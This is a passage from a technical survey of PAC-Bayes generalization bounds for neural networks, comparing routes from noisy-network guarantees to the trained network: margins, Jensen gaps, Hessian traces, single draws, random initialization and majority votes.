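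Weight noise changes a unit's input much less when the network's input is fixed before the noise is drawn than when it is chosen afterward to be the worst case. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of the 500 weights that feed one unit. For an input x fixed beforehand, the change in the unit's input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x‖. For the worst input of the same norm, chosen after the noise, the change is about σ√500‖x‖, or 22 times as large. The per-input condition has to hold with probability 1−1/√n instead of 1/2, but this adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

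Their version of the lemma allows exceptions. It adds to the bound the share of training inputs and the share of new inputs on which the network is not resilient. One can measure only the first share. Nagarajan and Kolter remark that simply assuming resilience on test data would be "cheating" in a generalization guarantee. The same complaint applies to the noise assumption, which is also about test data.

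They prove the missing part one layer at a time. The proof tracks several properties of each layer on a given input, such as the length of the layer's output, how strongly it responds to changes in earlier layers, and how far each unit's input is from zero, where a ReLU unit switches on or off. If the properties of the earlier layers hold at an input, noise changes those of the next layer only slightly. Each property can therefore serve as a margin. It holds with room to spare on the training data and is stable under noise, so the PAC-Bayes argument shows that it also holds on most new inputs. The proof repeats this for each layer, then applies the same argument to the real margin. Every step adds a complexity term, so the bound grows with the number of properties, which is proportional to the depth.

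The resulting bound contains no product of spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter note that these norms are often 2 or 3 in practice. They measured the quantities in the bound for networks with 40 units per layer, trained on MNIST. Most of the quantities that replace the product were between 1 and 100 and grew with depth d like 1.57^d. The corresponding term of Neyshabur and colleagues reached values between 1,000 and 100,000 and grew like 2.15^d. Over 28 layers, the difference in growth rates amounts to a factor of more than 6,000.

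The whole bound was nevertheless orders of magnitude larger than the earlier ones at moderate depth, and was smaller only for the 28-layer networks. This is because it is inversely proportional to the smallest distance from zero of any unit's input on any training example. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 50 million such inputs on 50,000 training examples, and the smallest distance among them will almost certainly be tiny. Leaving out the 5% of training examples with the smallest values reduced the term containing this distance by orders of magnitude, to about 10,000, and ignoring the half of the units with inputs closest to zero on each example reduced it to about 100. Neither variant is a valid bound. They show only that the problem comes from few units, those whose inputs are so close to zero that noise can switch them on or off. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to the properties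 they chose rather than to the general method, which seems fair, although they leave open how to allow for a few switching units.

### A leftover term

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, avoid both the product of norms and the layer-by-layer argument. They begin with classifiers whose score is a smooth function of the weights, such as deep networks without ReLU units. A second-order expansion of the score shows that noise changes a given example's margin by more than a set amount only with exponentially small probability. They use this in both directions, from the trained network to the noisy one on the training data and back again on new data. The result has the form

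L_D(w) ≤ a L_S^γ(w) + b KL(Q‖P)/(2n) + c exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ)) + a small term in ln(1/δ)/n,

where a and b are constants above 1, c equals 4(a+1) and is therefore above 8, and c₁ and c₂ grow as σ shrinks.

Their Q gives each weight its own noise, with variance 1/H_ii or σ², whichever is smaller, where H_ii is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to that weight. The KL divergence is then at most the squared distance from initialization divided by σ², plus a curvature term to which only weights with H_ii above 1/σ² contribute. In their experiments, few weights exceeded this threshold. A weight that has moved far during training should therefore lie in a flat direction, while one that has barely moved may have high curvature and still add little to this bound.

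The exponential term is the probability that noise changes a margin too much, and it does not contain n. Lemire Paquin and colleagues object that the bound therefore fails to converge to the training term as the data grow. They are right for a fixed σ, but one can choose σ as a function of n before seeing the data. If σ shrinks like 1/√(ln n), with a small enough constant, the exponential term falls like 1/n, while the distance term in KL/n is only a factor of ln n larger than it would be with a fixed σ. The bound then converges to the training term if the distance from initialization and the bounds on the score's derivatives stay fixed.

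The extension to ReLU networks has a more serious problem. Banerjee and colleagues treat a ReLU network as a deep linear network with some connections switched off, depending on the input. Noise can change which connections are active, so they replace γ in the training term with a margin at least 2G‖w‖ larger, where G is an upper limit on the length of the score's gradient with respect to the weights. In a plain ReLU network with d layers, multiplying all weights by t multiplies the score by t^d. Differentiating this with respect to t at t = 1 shows that the score equals (w·∇f)/d, so it never exceeds G‖w‖/d. The required margin is therefore at least 2d times the largest score the network can produce. No training example reaches it, so the margin loss is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

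Banerjee and colleagues argue that rescaling the weights can absorb the extra margin. This fails for a deep network because its gradient grows along with its weights, so G‖w‖ grows exactly as fast as the scores. Rescaling would work if G stayed fixed. They also call their bounds "meaningful and non-vacuous", which cannot be true of the full theorem for these networks. The distance and curvature terms may still be informative about generalization. Both grew with the share of random labels while the training error stayed at zero, and the bound shrank as the training set grew, unlike some norm-based bounds.

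### Networks that equal their own vote

Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, generalize the margin argument to any randomized predictor whose outputs concentrate around some value. They apply it to linear classifiers, deep ReLU networks and networks with one hidden layer. For networks with one hidden layer, the complexity term grows with √K/γ, where K is the number of hidden units, because the noise has to be very small for the outputs to concentrate. The bounds were vacuous in practice and got worse as the networks got wider.

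Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, then returned to the factor-of-two argument from the linear case. It requires the trained classifier to be the majority vote of its noisy copies, which is generally false for neural networks. They found that this is true for a type of network with one hidden layer that divides each input by its length and uses the activation function erf, an S-shaped curve close to the more common tanh.

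If a unit outputs the sign of its input and its weights carry Gaussian noise of the right scale, its average output is exactly the erf of a multiple of its noise-free input. So one can build a random predictor that picks a hidden unit with probability proportional to the size of its outgoing weight, adds noise to its incoming weights, and uses its output, +1 or −1, as a vote. Averaged over the noise and the choice of unit, this vote is the trained network's output F(x) divided by V, the sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights. In a two-class problem, the trained network is therefore the majority vote, and its error is at most twice that of the random predictor.

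A single random vote would often be wrong, so Biggs and Guedj take the majority of 500 independent votes. Each vote is right with probability ½(1 + yF(x)/V), so the margin matters again, but its effect is gradual. When yF(x)/V = 0.1, 55% of the votes are right on average, and the majority is wrong about 1.4% of the time. At 0.05, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time. Using more votes reduces the error, but the KL divergence is proportional to the number of votes.

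To keep the KL divergence small, they used a learned prior, centred on a second network trained from the same initialization on 60% of the data. On the two-class version of MNIST, this leaves 24,000 images for the bound. Even if the panel made no training errors, the bound would drop below 0.5 only if the KL divergence per vote were less than about 14. With their settings, this requires an average squared distance of about 0.5 or less between the incoming weights of corresponding units in the two networks, where the average is weighted by the units' outgoing weights. The bound therefore depends on how similar the two trained networks are.

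Their bounds were below 1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They believed these were the first such bounds for networks with fixed weights on real data. The factor of two limits how tight the bounds can get, because a random predictor with a training error of 10% gives a bound above 20%. The 2026 bounds of Göring and colleagues for fixed networks are much tighter.

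With more than two classes, the average of the scores and the majority vote can disagree, and the proof fails. Biggs and Guedj then assume that the trained network's test error is at most twice the random predictor's, and check empirically that the average and the vote nearly agree. Their assumption is the noise assumption with a factor of two, for a different kind of noise, so their bounds for more than two classes also depend on an assumption about test error.

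## What other routes lead from the noisy network to the trained one?

Margin bounds are loose because they require the noise to leave nearly every score almost unchanged, which permits only a very small σ. A guarantee for the trained network only needs a limit on how far noise can lower the test loss. Some guarantees don't need this limit because they cover a different predictor that is just as usable.

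### Comparing the two Jensen gaps

Write G_D(w) = L_D(w) − E[L_D(w+ε)] for the Jensen gap of the test loss, and G_S(w) for the same quantity on the training loss. The PAC-Bayes theorem limits the noisy test loss to the noisy training loss plus a complexity term C. Adding G_D(w) to both sides gives

L_D(w) ≤ E[L_S(w+ε)] + C + G_D(w).

By definition, the noisy training loss is L_S(w) − G_S(w), so

L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + C + G_D(w) − G_S(w).

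Lemire Paquin and colleagues build their theory on this inequality, in which derandomization adds the term G_D − G_S. The theory no longer needs to assume that noise raises the test loss. If noise lowers the training and test losses by 0.03 each, the term is zero. If it lowers the test loss by 0.03 and raises the training loss by 0.01, the term is 0.04.

The bound from the noise assumption contains the noisy training loss. At a fixed σ, noise raises that loss by an amount that does not vanish as the training set grows. In the inequality above, the rise in test loss offsets this increase, so only their difference remains.

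That difference is itself a generalization gap. Let g_w(x,y) be the loss at w on the example (x,y) minus the average loss on that example under noise. Then G_S is the average of g_w over the training set, and G_D is its expectation on new data. Because training picks w, the limit has to hold for every w in some set at once. Lemire Paquin and colleagues take all weight vectors of length at most R and bound the Rademacher complexity of the functions g_w, which measures how well the best w in the set can match random plus or minus signs assigned to the training examples.

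Smoothness keeps this complexity low. If a little noise hardly changes the slope of the loss, then g_w hardly changes as w moves, and choosing w after seeing the data leaves little room to overfit. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + 2√π (Rσ/√n) sqrt(β²J + ℓ²H) + 8σ²B sqrt(2 ln(8/δ)/n) + sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

Here ℓ bounds how fast the loss changes with the network's scores, and β bounds how fast that slope changes. J and H measure the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples, and σ²B bounds |g_w| for every example. At a fixed σ, every term after L_S(w) shrinks as n grows. A larger σ lowers the KL divergence but raises the two middle terms, so the best σ is again a compromise, even though the training loss is now computed without noise.

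Suppose a linear classifier has ten classes, inputs of length at most 1, R = 10, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01. The loss is the sum of a sigmoid of each wrong class's lead over the correct class, divided by 9 so that it lies between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.41, the KL divergence is about 300 and the terms after L_S(w) are 0.055, 0.012 and 0.056, or 0.123 in total. The classical Rademacher bound for the same classifiers adds 0.167. In their own comparisons, Lemire Paquin and colleagues also find their bound tighter at moderate R and comparable at larger R.

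However, the loss in this example is not the error rate. A misclassified input may have a loss as low as 1/18, so the error rate can be up to 18 times the loss. Multiplying 0.123 by 18 gives 2.2, which is vacuous. With two classes, the factor would be 2.

For neural networks the constants are harder to obtain. The theorem needs scores that are twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU units. The available bound on B contains the products of the layers' spectral norms that made the simplest margin bounds so loose, though here they are multiplied by σ². J and H also depend on the worst weights of length at most R, which nobody can compute.

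Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested the bound on the one-hidden-layer erf networks of Biggs and Guedj, trained on MNIST. They replaced the worst case in J and H with the largest value reached during training, so their figures are optimistic. Even so, both their bound and Biggs and Guedj's margin bound equalled 1 at the true sample size. To compare the two bounds, they evaluated the formulas as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion training images.

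With these fictitious sample sizes, the new smoothness bound grew more slowly with network width than the margin bound did. According to the fitted exponents, ten times as many hidden units multiplied the margin bound by 5.7 and the smoothness bound by 1.9 at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.05, the factors were 2.9 and 2.4. The actual test error fell slightly at both learning rates, so neither bound followed the real trend, though the smoothness bound was closer to it.

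They also turned the J and H terms into a penalty and added it to the training loss of an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These terms depend on how the weights are scaled, and the network contained normalization layers. The penalty brought no meaningful improvement when they computed it on the original weights, but it helped when they first merged each normalization step into the weights before it or divided each layer's weights by their norm. At a batch size of 4,096, the merged version raised test accuracy from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%, depending on how precisely they estimated the penalty. The gains were larger when a fifth of the training labels were wrong.

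The CIFAR-10 experiments test a penalty suggested by the bound but give no certificate. The penalty uses derivatives at the current weights and leaves out the worst case, the noise, and the norm of the weights. The experiments compare it only with training without the penalty, so they don't show an advantage over SAM.

### Expanding the loss to second order

A second-order expansion can replace both Jensen gaps with curvatures. Let T_S and T_D be the Hessian traces of the training and test losses at w. If the Hessian of each loss changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, Taylor's theorem gives

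rise in loss under noise = (σ²/2) T ± (ρ/6) E‖ε‖³, with E‖ε‖³ ≈ σ³k^(3/2).

Substituting this into the inequality with the two gaps yields

L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + C + (σ²/2)(T_S − T_D) + (ρ/3) σ³k^(3/2).

We can measure T_S but not T_D. One can either assume that T_D is nonnegative and drop it, which is the small-σ form of the noise assumption, or prove that the two traces are close, which takes another uniform argument like the one for g_w. Expanding only the training loss does not derandomize the bound, because the left-hand side is still the noisy test loss.

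Suppose we drop T_D and ignore the remainder. With a prior as wide as the noise and centred at distance r from w, the KL divergence is r²/(2σ²), so the bound adds about

(σ²/2) T_S + r/(2σ√n).

The sum is smallest when σ³ = r/(2T_S√n), where it equals 1.5 T_S^(1/3) (r/(2√n))^(2/3). Flatter solutions therefore get a smaller bound, but distance from the prior's centre matters more than curvature, because r is raised to the power 2/3 and T_S only to 1/3. In the running example, with r = 30 and 50,000 examples, a trace of 1,000 gives a sum of 2.5. The sum drops below 1 only if the trace over all million weights is below about 66.

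At a trace of 66, the best σ is 0.1, which makes the noise vector 100 units long. Keeping the remainder below 0.1 would require ρ < 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the curvature in every direction would have to stay practically constant over distances longer than the weight vector. This worst-case remainder is pessimistic, because the noise is symmetric and the third-order terms of the expansion therefore average to zero. The next surviving term is σ⁴/8 times the Laplacian of the Laplacian, but bounding it requires control of fourth derivatives, and ReLU networks do not have a Hessian at their kinks. Bounds of this type are thus reliable at small σ, where the KL divergence is large, but doubtful at the larger σ where they could be informative.

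They also have the problem that rescaling the layers changes the trace. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to fix this by measuring curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. They use the trace of G⁻¹ times the Hessian, and prove that at a minimum of the loss this trace does not depend on how the network is parametrized.

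The proof assumes that G is invertible. In a ReLU network it isn't, because moving the weights along a rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so G is zero in that direction. Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G in their experiments and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that the diagonal estimate is only approximately invariant.

### Drawing the noise once and keeping it

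One can draw the noise once, rather than for each prediction, and use w+ε as an ordinary fixed network. Bounds for such a network are called disintegrated because they contain no average over Q. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret began this line of work in 2007.

The proof is shorter than that of the ordinary theorem. Fix in advance the procedure that turns a training set S into a posterior Q, draw S, and then draw one weight vector v from Q. Consider the quantity

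X = e^(n kl(L_S(v) ‖ L_D(v))) × P(v)/Q(v).

Averaging over v drawn from Q cancels Q(v) and leaves an average over v drawn from P. Because P does not depend on S, the average over S is at most 2√n for each fixed v. By Markov's inequality, X is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Taking logarithms gives

kl(L_S(v) ‖ L_D(v)) ≤ ( ln(Q(v)/P(v)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

In this bound, the log ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the one vector we drew replaces the KL divergence. For two Gaussians of width σ whose centres are a distance r apart, this log ratio has mean r²/(2σ²), which is the usual KL divergence, and standard deviation r/σ. At r = 10 and σ = 0.1 it is about 5,000 ± 100, so certifying one draw loosens the bound very little.

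Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, found the log ratio hard to minimize during training because it varies so much from draw to draw. In the same example with a million weights, its gradient with respect to the centre w has a useful part of length 1,000 and a random part of length 10,000. They replaced the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far Q lies from P, which does not depend on the draw. For these two Gaussians it equals r²/σ², twice the KL divergence. If the stored network makes no training errors, then with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 the log-ratio version gives an error bound of about 0.095 and the Rényi version 0.18. They still got better results with the Rényi version because it is easier to optimize. They trained the prior on separate data to keep r small.

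None of this covers the centre w. The bound can fail on a set of draws of total probability δ, and w can always belong to that set because it has probability zero under Q. Shrinking σ until every draw is very close to w doesn't help, because the log ratio grows as σ shrinks, reaching about 50 million at r = 10 and σ = 0.001.

The 1−δ probability is also over the training set and the draw together. With δ = 0.01, for at least 90% of training sets, at least 90% of draws satisfy the bound. Drawing ten networks and keeping the best requires using δ/10 for each, which adds only ln 10 to the numerator.

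This is a good solution for many purposes, because it gives a fixed network with a valid certificate and requires no assumption about how noise affects test error. However, the noise reduces accuracy. For the MNIST networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the loss in accuracy was large with a random prior centre and small with a learned one.

### Using the random initialization as the noise

Training usually starts from random weights, so the trained network is already a random draw. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, apply the single-draw argument to this randomness. The prior is the distribution of the initial weights, and the posterior is the distribution of the weights after training. Unlike the bounds for a perturbed copy, theirs covers the trained network itself, with no noise added.

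The difficulty is to find the posterior's density at the final weights. For gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, it has a simple form. If nearby training paths converge, probability piles up around the path, and the log density along it grows at a rate equal to the Hessian trace of the training objective. Starting at w₀ and training for time τ to reach w, the bound is

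kl(L_S(w) ‖ L_D(w)) ≤ ( ln(P(w₀)/P(w)) + ∫₀^τ (Hessian trace) dt + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

In a single direction with constant curvature a, gradient flow for time τ shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of e^(aτ) and adds aτ to the numerator. Shrinking that distance 100 times therefore adds ln 100, or about 4.6, and a flat direction adds nothing. If a network makes no errors on 50,000 training examples, an error bound of 0.1 allows a numerator of about 5,300. That is enough to shrink the distance a hundredfold in about 1,100 directions if the other terms are negligible.

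A large positive Hessian trace of the test loss makes the noise assumption more likely to hold, but a large positive Hessian trace of the training objective along the path loosens this bound. The integral also grows without limit as training continues, because the distribution of final weights concentrates on the minima. The training time must be fixed in advance or chosen from a short list, and choosing from a list loosens the bound slightly.

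For ordinary gradient descent, Clerico and colleagues require a learning rate of at most 1/(2M), where M bounds the curvature along the path. Foret and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 24 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which would require a learning rate of about 0.02 or less. The objective must also be smooth along the path, which is generally not true for ReLU networks. The argument extends to stochastic gradient descent. Clerico and colleagues left testing the bound's tightness to future work, so they haven't shown that it is informative for realistic networks.

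### Taking a majority vote

Another way to get a fixed predictor is to let all the noisy copies vote. For an example (x,y), let q(x,y) be the share of noisy copies that get it wrong. If the vote is wrong, then q ≥ ½, so the vote's error on the example, 0 or 1, is at most 2q. Averaging over new data gives

L_D(vote) ≤ 2 E[L_D(w+ε)].

The proof also works for more than two classes, because if a wrong class gets at least as many votes as the correct one, at most half of the copies are right. The result requires no condition on the noise, but it applies to the vote, which for a neural network usually differs from the trained network. Computing the vote also takes many forward passes per prediction, and any finite number of copies only approximates it.

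The factor of two is often pessimistic. Squaring the inequality behind the proof gives another bound on the vote's error, 4E[q²], where q is the fraction of noisy copies that misclassify an example. If 10% of the copies misclassify each example, the squared bound is 0.04 and the factor-two bound is 0.2, while the vote's true error is 0. If the copies all make the same mistakes, q is always 0 or 1 and the squared bound is twice the factor-two bound. Noisy copies of one network resemble each other, so the squared bound may not help much.

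Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, generalize the argument to any fixed classifier. Let a be the noisy network's average error on the examples that the trained network gets right, and b its average error on those that the trained network gets wrong. Splitting the noisy error between the two groups gives

E[L_D(w+ε)] = b L_D(w) + a (1 − L_D(w)),

and if b > a, solving for the trained network's error gives

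L_D(w) = ( E[L_D(w+ε)] − a ) / (b − a).

For the majority vote, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ ½, which again yields the factor of two. The identity also restates the noise assumption. Since

E[L_D(w+ε)] − L_D(w) = a (1 − L_D(w)) − (1 − b) L_D(w),

the assumption holds when noise breaks at least as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones.

Turning the identity into a bound requires lower limits on a and b for new data. Leblanc and Germain prove PAC-Bayes bounds for both quantities, but only for a classifier fixed before seeing the data. Their limit on b uses only the training examples that the classifier gets wrong, so if a neural network fits its training set perfectly, the training data provide no information about b.

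They therefore use a weighted vote over a finite list of classifiers, where the structure of the predictor limits b. With three voters of equal weight, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are, so b ≥ 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. With weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, b ≥ 0.9 and the factor is 1.11. In general, b is at least the weight of the heavier group when the weights are split into two groups as evenly as possible. With hundreds of voters of similar weight, the split can be nearly even, so the factor returns to about 2. The same happens for a vote over a continuum of noisy networks.

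Leblanc and Germain tested their bound on twelve datasets with votes of simple threshold rules or of 200 decision trees. It was at least as tight as the older bounds on all twelve. Four of the results, in per cent, illustrate what this can cost:

| Dataset | Factor-two bound | Test error | New bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Sensor | 16.8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
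| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7 | 17.1 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| MNIST | 26.9 | 8.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 |

The two methods train different votes, so their test errors differ. On MNIST, the new bound is one point above its classifier's test error, but that classifier makes almost three times as many mistakes as the one trained with the factor-two bound. The new method moves weight from the smallest voters to the largest, which raises the limit on b, but letting a few trees dominate the vote probably loses most of the benefit of voting. Another version of their method, with a different distribution over the weights, had a test error of 4.3% on MNIST but a bound of 31.3%. They leave neural networks to future work.

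### The routes side by side

| Route | Predictor covered | Condition | Extra cost | Can training data verify the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise assumption | trained network | noise does not lower the test loss on average | none | no, it takes held-out data |
| Margins | trained network | noise rarely changes any score by much | margin loss in place of training error, and a very small σ | yes, the weights alone suffice for the simplest version |
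| Jensen gap | trained network | smooth loss and activations, weights of length at most R | terms that grow with σ and shrink like 1/√n | in principle, but nobody can compute the worst case over all weights |
| Hessian trace | trained network | limited higher derivatives, and a test trace that is non-negative or close to the training trace | (σ²/2) × training trace, plus a remainder | only the training trace |
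| Single draw | one perturbed network, stored and reused | none beyond the PAC-Bayes theorem | accuracy lost to noise, and a doubled divergence in the Rényi version | nothing to verify |
| Random initialization | trained network | smooth training objective, small learning rate | Hessian trace added up over the whole of training | yes, along the training path |
| Majority vote | vote of the noisy copies | none beyond the PAC-Bayes theorem | a factor of two, and many forward passes | nothing to verify |
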